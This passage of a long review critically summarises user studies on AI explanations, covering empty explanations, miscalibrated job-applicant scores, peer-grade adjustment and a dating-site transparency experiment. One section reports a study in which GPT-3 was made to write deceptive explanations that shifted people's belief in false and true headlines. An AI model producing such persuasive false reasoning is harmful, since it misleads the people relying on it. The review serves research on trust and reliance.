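The experiment was very small, and all the participants were Germans with a background in IT. A gap of 0 to 4 between two groups of ten would appear by chance about 9% of the time. The empty explanation for the salad also contained some information, since it promised that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason was worthless, but the promise mattered because the mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would affect her weight loss too much. People without explanations apparently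 never saw this promise. The four who chose the salad after an empty explanation said they wanted the best possible result for her, which was a sensible response to what the app had told them.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger test in which 189 people had to work out the best age for imaginary Americans to start drawing their state pension. After each practice problem, one group saw only the right answer. A second group also saw an empty explanation, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. A third group instead saw a real explanation with the answer, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments.

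In a test without help, people who had seen real explanations were off by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 years after empty explanations and 2.9 after none. People were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were real or empty, so users who like an explanation have not necessarily learned anything from it. Empty explanations did not make people more satisfied with their practice than no explanations did. Shymanski and colleagues did not measure trust, but they cite an experiment by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had given them. Empty explanations from a machine may therefore have less effect on trust than the nutrition app results suggest.

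### Job applicants with scores that were too low

A detailed explanation of a wrong output should help people catch the error, because it gives them more to check than an empty explanation does. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* with 218 German speakers, about 40% of whom had experience selecting job applicants. Participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. An algorithm scored each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%, and participants then gave their own rating on the same scale.

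Three of the scores were accurate, meaning they matched the judgement of six graduate students in organisational psychology. The other three were 40 percentage points too low. Everyone saw both kinds, in blocks of three.

Hunsicker and colleagues measured reliance by the absolute difference between each person's rating and the algorithm's score. A smaller difference counts as more reliance. Suppose an applicant deserves 60% and a participant gives a rating of 50%. If the algorithm shows 20%, the difference is |20 − 50| = 30 points. If it shows the correct 60%, the difference is |60 − 50| = 10 points.

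The average deviation was 26.9 points from the wrong scores and 14.7 from the accurate ones. This difference alone does not show that people noticed the errors. The participant in the example gave the same rating both times and may have ignored the score. But most people evidently did not ignore it. Someone who rated every applicant correctly would have deviated from the wrong scores by 40 points, so an average of 27 suggests that the low scores lowered people's ratings. Hunsicker and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

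### The part played by surprise

Participants' surprise at the wrong scores is better evidence that they noticed the errors. After rating each applicant, they said how much they agreed that the algorithm had returned a value they expected. On a five-point scale where higher means more surprising, their answers averaged 3.36 for wrong scores and 2.74 for accurate ones. They also trusted the algorithm less after wrong scores (2.53, compared with 2.97 after accurate ones).

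Hunsicker and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in trust came from surprise (expectation violation). Each extra point of expectation violation was associated with 0.72 points less trust, and wrong scores raised expectation violation by 0.62 points. The product, 0.45 points, accounts for the whole fall. The same calculation for reliance gives 0.62 × 8.54 = 5.3 points, less than half of the 12.3-point difference in deviation. Surprise isn't needed to explain the rest, because people who rate applicants from their CVs will end up further from a score that is far too low.

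The calculation assumes that surprise came first and lowered trust. Participants answered the questions about surprise and trust together, after giving their own rating, so someone who already distrusted the algorithm may have been more likely to call its score unexpected. The researchers also made expectation violation central only after registering a different analysis plan. It is still reasonable to think that surprise lowers trust, and this fits the results for people who saw only the gauge in the later E-meter experiment.

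### What the explanations changed

Half the participants also saw a bar chart explaining each score. It showed how much five factors, such as final grade and English skills, had counted for or against the applicant. When a score was too low, the researchers shifted the bars down as well, so the explanation was detectably wrong. For one applicant, the chart showed her final grade counting strongly against her and her English somewhat against her, although her CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English.

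The charts did not help people detect the errors. People who saw them were no more surprised by the wrong scores than people who did not, and their own estimates stayed closer to those scores. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. Hunsicker and colleagues show the group averages only in a graph, but the published correlations imply that the charts reduced the deviation from wrong scores by 4 to 5 points, from about 29 to about 25. People without a chart would typically have given about 49% to an applicant who deserved 60% but received a score of 20%, while people with a chart would have given about 45%.

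This result was exploratory, and the paper overstates its certainty. The test statistic for the difference between wrong and accurate scores corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007, not below 0.001 as printed. That is still fairly strong evidence, but it comes from one kind of chart and from errors that were always large and in the same direction.

The charts changed reliance, but trust was almost the same with and without them. They did make people feel that they understood the algorithm better (3.04 compared with 2.58 out of 5). Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of an explanation can be convincing, as it was at the copying machine. People may instead have read the charts and taken them as further evidence. If an applicant's score is low and a chart shows her grade counting against her, a reader may see two separate reasons against her, although both come from the same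 faulty calculation.

### More trust but no more reliance

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, studied "bogus explanations", which sound plausible but are unrelated to how the system reached its answer. Eighty people guessed whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last. They then saw an AI system's predictions, which were right only half the time, and could change their answers. Half the participants also saw an explanation of each prediction, which ChatGPT had written around a line of the lyrics that the researchers picked at random.

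Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw none. But people who saw explanations reported more trust, with a median of −0.22 compared with −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Taken at face value, the explanations increased people's trust in the system but made them less likely to follow it.

The evidence for either effect is weak. The difference in switching is only three people, and when the AI disagreed with them, both groups switched about 8% of the time on average. The people who saw explanations also took longer over their first answers and got more of them right, so they had less reason to change. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and both medians were negative, so the typical participant distrusted the system with or without explanations. Spillner and colleagues acknowledge finding no statistical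 difference in people's willingness to switch.

The researchers did find that people were poor at recognising bogus explanations. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, although the researchers had said that the AI used only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. No participant remarked on the discrepancy. One noticed that some explanations contradicted each other, though each sounded plausible on its own.

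The order of events may explain why people followed the explained job scores more closely but not the explained song predictions. The people guessing about songs had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, while the people rating applicants saw the AI's score first, when they might not yet have had a firm opinion to defend.

### Reasons to believe something false

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate statements, including news headlines, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI system's verdict and could change their rating. Some saw only a label, such as "This is false", while others also saw an explanation. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote both honest explanations and deceptive ones, which argued that a false statement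 was true or a true one false.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by a further 0.72. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by labels, but trust did not increase the additional effect of an explanation. Asking users how much they trust AI would therefore be a poor way to find out who is vulnerable to a false explanation.

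Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This difference could arise even if lies are no more convincing. Someone who already believes a true headline can raise their rating only a little after reading an honest explanation that supports it, but can lower it a lot after reading a deceptive one that contradicts it.

The researchers selected the explanations most relevant to each headline, so GPT-3's average explanation might have been less persuasive. Newer models write much better arguments and would probably need less selection.

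Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning the conclusion would not follow even if everything in the explanation were true. These raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than valid ones. For true headlines, the difference was not statistically significant. People could therefore recognize some bad explanations, at least when the fault was in the argument and spotting it took no outside knowledge.

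### When explanations help people catch errors

People catch more errors when an explanation contradicts itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a supposed AI system called Theta. In one wrong answer, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and they came with different questions from the consistent ones, so the questions may explain some of the gap.

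Links to sources helped too. The researchers varied whether Theta gave an explanation, three links, both or neither, and recorded how often people agreed with it:

| What Theta gave | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

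In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what calibrated trust requires. They did so even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the links' benefit when Theta was wrong, perhaps because people who had read a fluent paragraph saw less need to check it.

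These results suggest that people catch an error when the evidence against it is easy to find. The populations of Brazil and South America appeared in the same paragraph, and people could click a link to check. Highlighting made some errors just as easy to spot in the later E-meter experiment. But in the hiring experiment, people had to compare five bars with a page of details about the applicant to catch a wrong chart. They had all the information they needed, but many probably did not make the comparison.

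Explanations can also improve decisions without helping people catch errors. In Kim's experiment, Theta was right half the time. Explanations raised people's accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7%, because people gained more by following its right answers than they lost by following its wrong ones. The gain should be larger with a more accurate system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made their decisions more accurate, mainly because people followed the system more, whether it was right or wrong.

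The car experiment also shows how people can misread extra information about a system. The AI combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on the car's specifications, and some participants could see both. They followed the advice more when the two assessments agreed, although Mishra and colleagues had arranged the cases so that the AI was no more accurate when they did. Seeing the two disagree did not change people's decisions. In ordinary use, agreement between two assessments is often a good sign, so the participants' reasoning was reasonable, but it did not help them find the errors.

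Asking people questions may work better than giving them explanations. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that when the system asked questions, people became more likely to follow its right suggestions and less likely to follow its wrong ones. Written explanations barely changed their reliance. Danry and colleagues cite earlier work in which questions helped people recognise logically flawed statements better than explanations from an always-correct system did. A question makes people look for the evidence themselves. Even with questions, though, participants in *Engaging with AI* still tended to follow the system when it was wrong.

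### Who is responsible for the answer

Researchers who study misleading explanations usually measure trust or reliance and seldom ask people how much control they felt. Explanations can restore some of the feeling of control over a self-driving car, but none of the experiments on misleading explanations shows whether a false one would do the same. Hunsicker and colleagues asked participants how involved they had been in the decisions and who was responsible for the consequences, but did not report the answers.

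*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Two hundred people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. The AI was right half the time, and about half the participants also saw which features of the car had most influenced its answer. On average, the AI's answers led each participant to change 1.0 right answers to wrong ones and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones.

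People who found the AI's reasoning clearer also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result. Those who trusted it more or held it more responsible followed its wrong advice more often. In the statistical model, the path from clarity to following wrong advice is 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.21 through trust and 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.22 through responsibility. With trust and responsibility held constant, people who found the reasoning clearer followed wrong advice less often (−0.26). The three values add up to about 0.17, so overall, people who found the AI clearer were misled slightly more often.

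Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can help people evaluate advice but also encourage them to leave the decision to the machine. Their experiment only partly supports this. They assigned the explanations at random but measured clarity, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire at the end, so people may have called the AI clear and competent because they had often followed it. The explanations correlated only weakly with being misled (0.11), and this could easily be due to chance.

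The finding about responsibility resembles the one from the business scenarios, in which students felt a decision was slightly less their own after reading the AI's detailed reasoning. But people can hold a machine responsible without feeling that they lack control. For example, a manager may feel entirely free to choose whom she hires and still blame the algorithm's score if she chooses badly.

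## Peer grades and a dating site: when people want to know how a system decided

A manager who hires with the help of an algorithm can ignore its score, but the job applicant can't. A loan applicant rejected by a bank's software is in the same position. Both applicants can influence the decision somewhat through what they submit, but they have little or no actual control once the system has made it. They don't have to decide whether to rely on the output, because it applies to them either way. They may still want to know how the system reached it, and the answer may affect how much they trust the system.

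### One grade and three explanations

In a large university class on human-computer interaction, each teaching assistant graded a different group of students, and those with harsher graders were upset. They calmed down when the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically, but became upset again when the instructor announced the original and adjusted grades side by side.

This episode inspired an experiment in an online course. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, analysed data from 103 students who had graded their own and other students' essays. Certification depended on the grades from peers.

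An algorithm adjusted the peers' grades before combining them. Algorithms of this type start with provisional grades and use them to estimate how harsh and how consistent each grader is. They then revise the grades using those estimates, and repeat both steps until the grades and estimates stop changing much. Kizilcec cites work by Piech and colleagues in which such adjustments made peer grades 30% more accurate.

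Kizilcec randomly assigned students to one of three versions of the page that announced their grade. In the first, 39 students saw the grade and a sentence saying their peers had given it. In the second, 34 students also read that a statistical procedure had corrected for easy and harsh graders and for each grader's accuracy. In the third, 30 students read this explanation and saw each peer's original grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

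Suppose a student gives her own essay 16 out of 20, and four peers give it 10, 11, 13 and 14, an average of 12. The algorithm estimates that the first peer marks everyone 2 points too low, so it raises the 10 to a 12 and leaves the other grades unchanged. Her final grade is (12 + 11 + 13 + 14) ÷ 4 = 12.5. A real system would also give more weight to the more consistent graders. On the first version of the page, she sees only the 12.5. On the second, she also learns that the procedure corrects for harsh graders. On the third, she can see that the correction raised her grade by half a point, that her final grade is 3.5 points below the one she gave herself, and that her peers' original grades differed by up to 4 points.

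### How trust depended on the grade

Right after seeing their grade, students answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade them fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. A student's expectations counted as violated if the grade she gave herself was more than 2 points above the one she received, as in the example.

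| What students saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when the grade was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and peers' grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The imagined student would typically have scored about 3.0 for trust with the grade alone, 3.7 with the procedure explained, and 2.8 when she also saw her peers' grades. If she had given herself a 13, the three scores would have been about 4.2, 3.7 and 3.9. Trust fell as the grade dropped further below the one students had given themselves, both when they saw the grade alone (a correlation of −0.59) and when they also saw the procedure and their peers' grades (−0.55). There was no such relationship when only the procedure was explained.

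Kizilcec concludes that explaining the procedure restored disappointed students' trust, that the extra detail destroyed it again, and that explanations made no difference to satisfied students. The effect of a disappointing grade depended on the explanation, and this interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the separate conclusions are less secure. When students saw only their grade, disappointed students trusted the system 1.16 points less than satisfied students did. Explaining the procedure removed this gap, partly because disappointed students trusted the system more (by 0.70 points) and partly because satisfied students trusted it less (by 0.48 points).

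The published averages and spreads imply groups of roughly 15 to 20 people. In groups that small, chance would produce the 0.70-point gain among disappointed students about 8% of the time and the 0.48-point fall among satisfied students about 10% of the time. The evidence that the explanation reassured disappointed students is therefore only slightly stronger than the evidence that it unsettled satisfied ones. Springer and Whittaker found both effects with the working mood meter, so both are more likely to be real here. The 0.95-point drop when disappointed students also saw their peers' grades is better supported, since chance would produce it only about 3% of the time.

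The trust score combined four questions, one of which was about understanding, which an explanation should raise directly. That question can't account for the whole gain, because its answers alone would have had to rise by 2.8 points on a five-point scale. A more serious problem is that the only question about trust concerned the other students. A student who read that the algorithm corrects for harsh graders might have become more confident in the algorithm and less confident in her peers, and the score could not have shown this.

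### Why more information undid the gain

Kizilcec offers two reasons why the peers' grades might have reduced trust. The grades may have confused students, and those who saw them reported understanding the system less well than those who read only about the procedure. Or the grades may have drawn attention away from the fairness of the procedure and back to the disappointing result. The second reason comes from procedural justice theory, which holds that people can accept a bad outcome if they think the process was fair.

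A third possibility is that the grades gave students a good reason for doubt. A student who sees that one peer gave her essay a 10 and another a 14 learns that peer grading is imprecise. The procedural explanation contained nothing she could check. It included the phrase "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few students can have understood, and an assurance that the adjustment dealt with bias. Kizilcec acknowledges that the explanation may have worked only because it presented the method as fair. An equally reassuring but uninformative sentence might have worked as well, but no group saw one.

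The results also don't show which students were right about their grades. Kizilcec reports no instructor grades for these essays, so a disappointed student may have received an unfair grade or may have overrated her work. If she overrated it, a drop in her trust would have left that trust less well calibrated.

The students' expectations also differed for reasons outside the experiment. Disappointed students had often received low grades, and people may resent a low grade even when they expected it. To separate the effect of surprise from that of a bad result, an experiment would have to give people an expectation and then randomly decide whether to meet it.

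### Two matches, five or ten

For *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 people for an experiment with an invented dating site, smartmatch.com, supposedly run by matching algorithms. According to Penn State's news article *To explain or not?*, the participants lived in the United States and described themselves as single. They answered typical questions about their interests and what they wanted in a partner. They then read that the site normally produced five "Top Picks" for each user.

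Some participants saw the promised five, while others saw two or ten, with a message that this was not the usual number. Each participant got a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a concise one or none. With three results and three levels of explanation, there were nine groups of about 25 people each. Comparing two groups of that size will reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.8 standard deviations.

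Participants could request more information about their results before rating their trust in the site. The two published summaries of the findings agree about participants who received too few matches but not about the other participants.

| Top Picks shown | What helped trust, according to Sun and colleagues | What helped trust, according to Penn State |
|---|---|---|
| Two (fewer than promised) | A detailed explanation | A detailed explanation |
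| Five (as promised) | A concise explanation | People trusted the site without one |
| Ten (more than promised) | A detailed explanation | A simple explanation |

The paper's abstract deserves more weight than a news article because the researchers wrote it. Both describe only the direction of the effects and give no trust scores for the nine groups, so they don't show how much explanations changed trust.

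More interestingly, people also wanted reasons for a good surprise. Sun had expected them to accept ten matches without asking why. S. Shyam Sundar, another researcher on the study, suggests that someone who gets more matches than expected may worry that her criteria are too broad, while someone who gets fewer may think something is wrong with her. Ten matches are also not clearly better than five. A person looking for one partner may prefer a short list and may take a long one as a sign that the algorithm wasn't selective.

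The message about the usual number may also have created some of the demand for explanations. Few people would know how many matches a dating site normally finds, so they might not have wondered why they had two if the message hadn't told them that five was normal.

Penn State presents the experiment as evidence about when people want to know how an AI system works. But wanting an explanation is different from trusting a system more after getting one. A person may ask for an explanation out of curiosity and trust the system no more afterward, or be reassured by one she would never have requested. The share of people in each group who asked for more information would directly measure how much they wanted an explanation, but the article doesn't report it. Kizilcec's students could not ask for an explanation. Kizilcec's experiment was based on the theory that disappointed people look harder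 at whatever information they have, but it did not measure how closely anyone read the page.

The data are also older than the publication date suggests. According to Sundar's CV (Penn State, 2026), the team presented the experiment at a conference in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released. People who now ask chatbots every day to explain their answers may expect explanations in more situations.

### Does opacity lower trust?

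Both experiments suggest that the effect of an explanation depends on whether people got the result they expected, and that people who got less than they expected trust a system more if it explains how it works. Their results seem to differ on how much detail helps. The fullest explanation worked best for people with two matches, but disappointed students who received it trusted the grading no more than those who saw only a grade.

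The findings may differ because "detailed" can refer to different kinds of information. Kizilcec's fullest version added data about the student's own result, whereas Sun and colleagues write of detailed explanations of the algorithm. Kizilcec's middle version, which named the statistical procedure, may be the closer equivalent. If so, disappointed people in both experiments trusted the system more after reading how it worked. The dating site's equivalent of the peers' grades would be a list of everyone the algorithm had rejected for the user, with a compatibility score for each, which might also have reduced trust. The stakes may matter too, since the students' certificates depended on their grades, while the dating site was invented and could not lead to a real date.

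The peer-grading results give little support to the claim that opacity alone lowers trust. Of the six groups of students, the most trusting were those who got about the grade they expected and no explanation. Trust was low among students who also got no explanation but received a lower grade than they expected. When satisfied and disappointed students are averaged together, trust was about 3.6 with the grade alone, 3.7 with an explanation of the procedure and 3.3 with the fullest explanation, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

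However, students who saw only the grade may not have known there was anything to explain. The page misleadingly described the grade as the one they had received from their peers, although an algorithm had adjusted it. These students were more like the Facebook users who did not know that their feed was sorted than like people who know that a machine is judging them but can't see how. The dating site is a better test of how people respond when they know about the machine. There, a concise explanation apparently worked best even when the site delivered exactly what it had promised, so opacity may reduce trust slightly even when nothing has gone wrong.

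If people mostly question results that surprise them, they will miss errors that match their expectations. A student who overrates her essay and receives an equally inflated grade has no reason to ask how the system chose it. Surprise was also associated with lower trust among people rating job applicants, but they had each applicant's CV and could check whether a surprising score was wrong. A dating site user with two matches has no similar way to check how many she should have had.

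### An explanation without an appeal

Neither study reports how much control people felt, so any link between these explanations and felt control is an inference from other research. The closest evidence comes from the simulated self-driving car, where explanations restored less of passengers' feeling of control when the car did something other than what they had asked. A student who gave herself a 16 and received a 12.5 is in a similar position, because she can understand the adjustment but has no say in it. Users of the privacy add-on for web agents found it frustrating to learn about something they could not stop, and a student who learns that one harsh grader pulled down her mark may feel the same.

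An explanation could give people more control if it identified something they can change. A student who learned that three of her four graders wanted more evidence for her main claim could use that in her next essay. A dating site's user who learned that she had excluded everyone living more than ten miles away could widen her search. Telling the student that a statistical procedure corrects for harsh graders would not help her with this essay or the next one.

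Such an explanation may instead make people less interested in control. A student who believes the algorithm has already dealt with unfair graders has less reason to ask for a second opinion. This is fine if the algorithm works well, but if it doesn't, the explanation discourages students from making justified complaints.

Kizilcec recommends transparency that is "not too little and not too much", with information about the procedure for users whose expectations the system has violated. This is sensible advice for a designer who wants to maintain trust, but hiding the individual grades because they reduced trust would make a wrong grade harder to challenge. A student would need them to show how far her graders disagreed and how the algorithm handled the disagreement.

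Adding an appeal might not restore the trust, as Vaccaro's research on removed social media posts suggests, but it would give a student with a wrong grade some chance of getting it changed.
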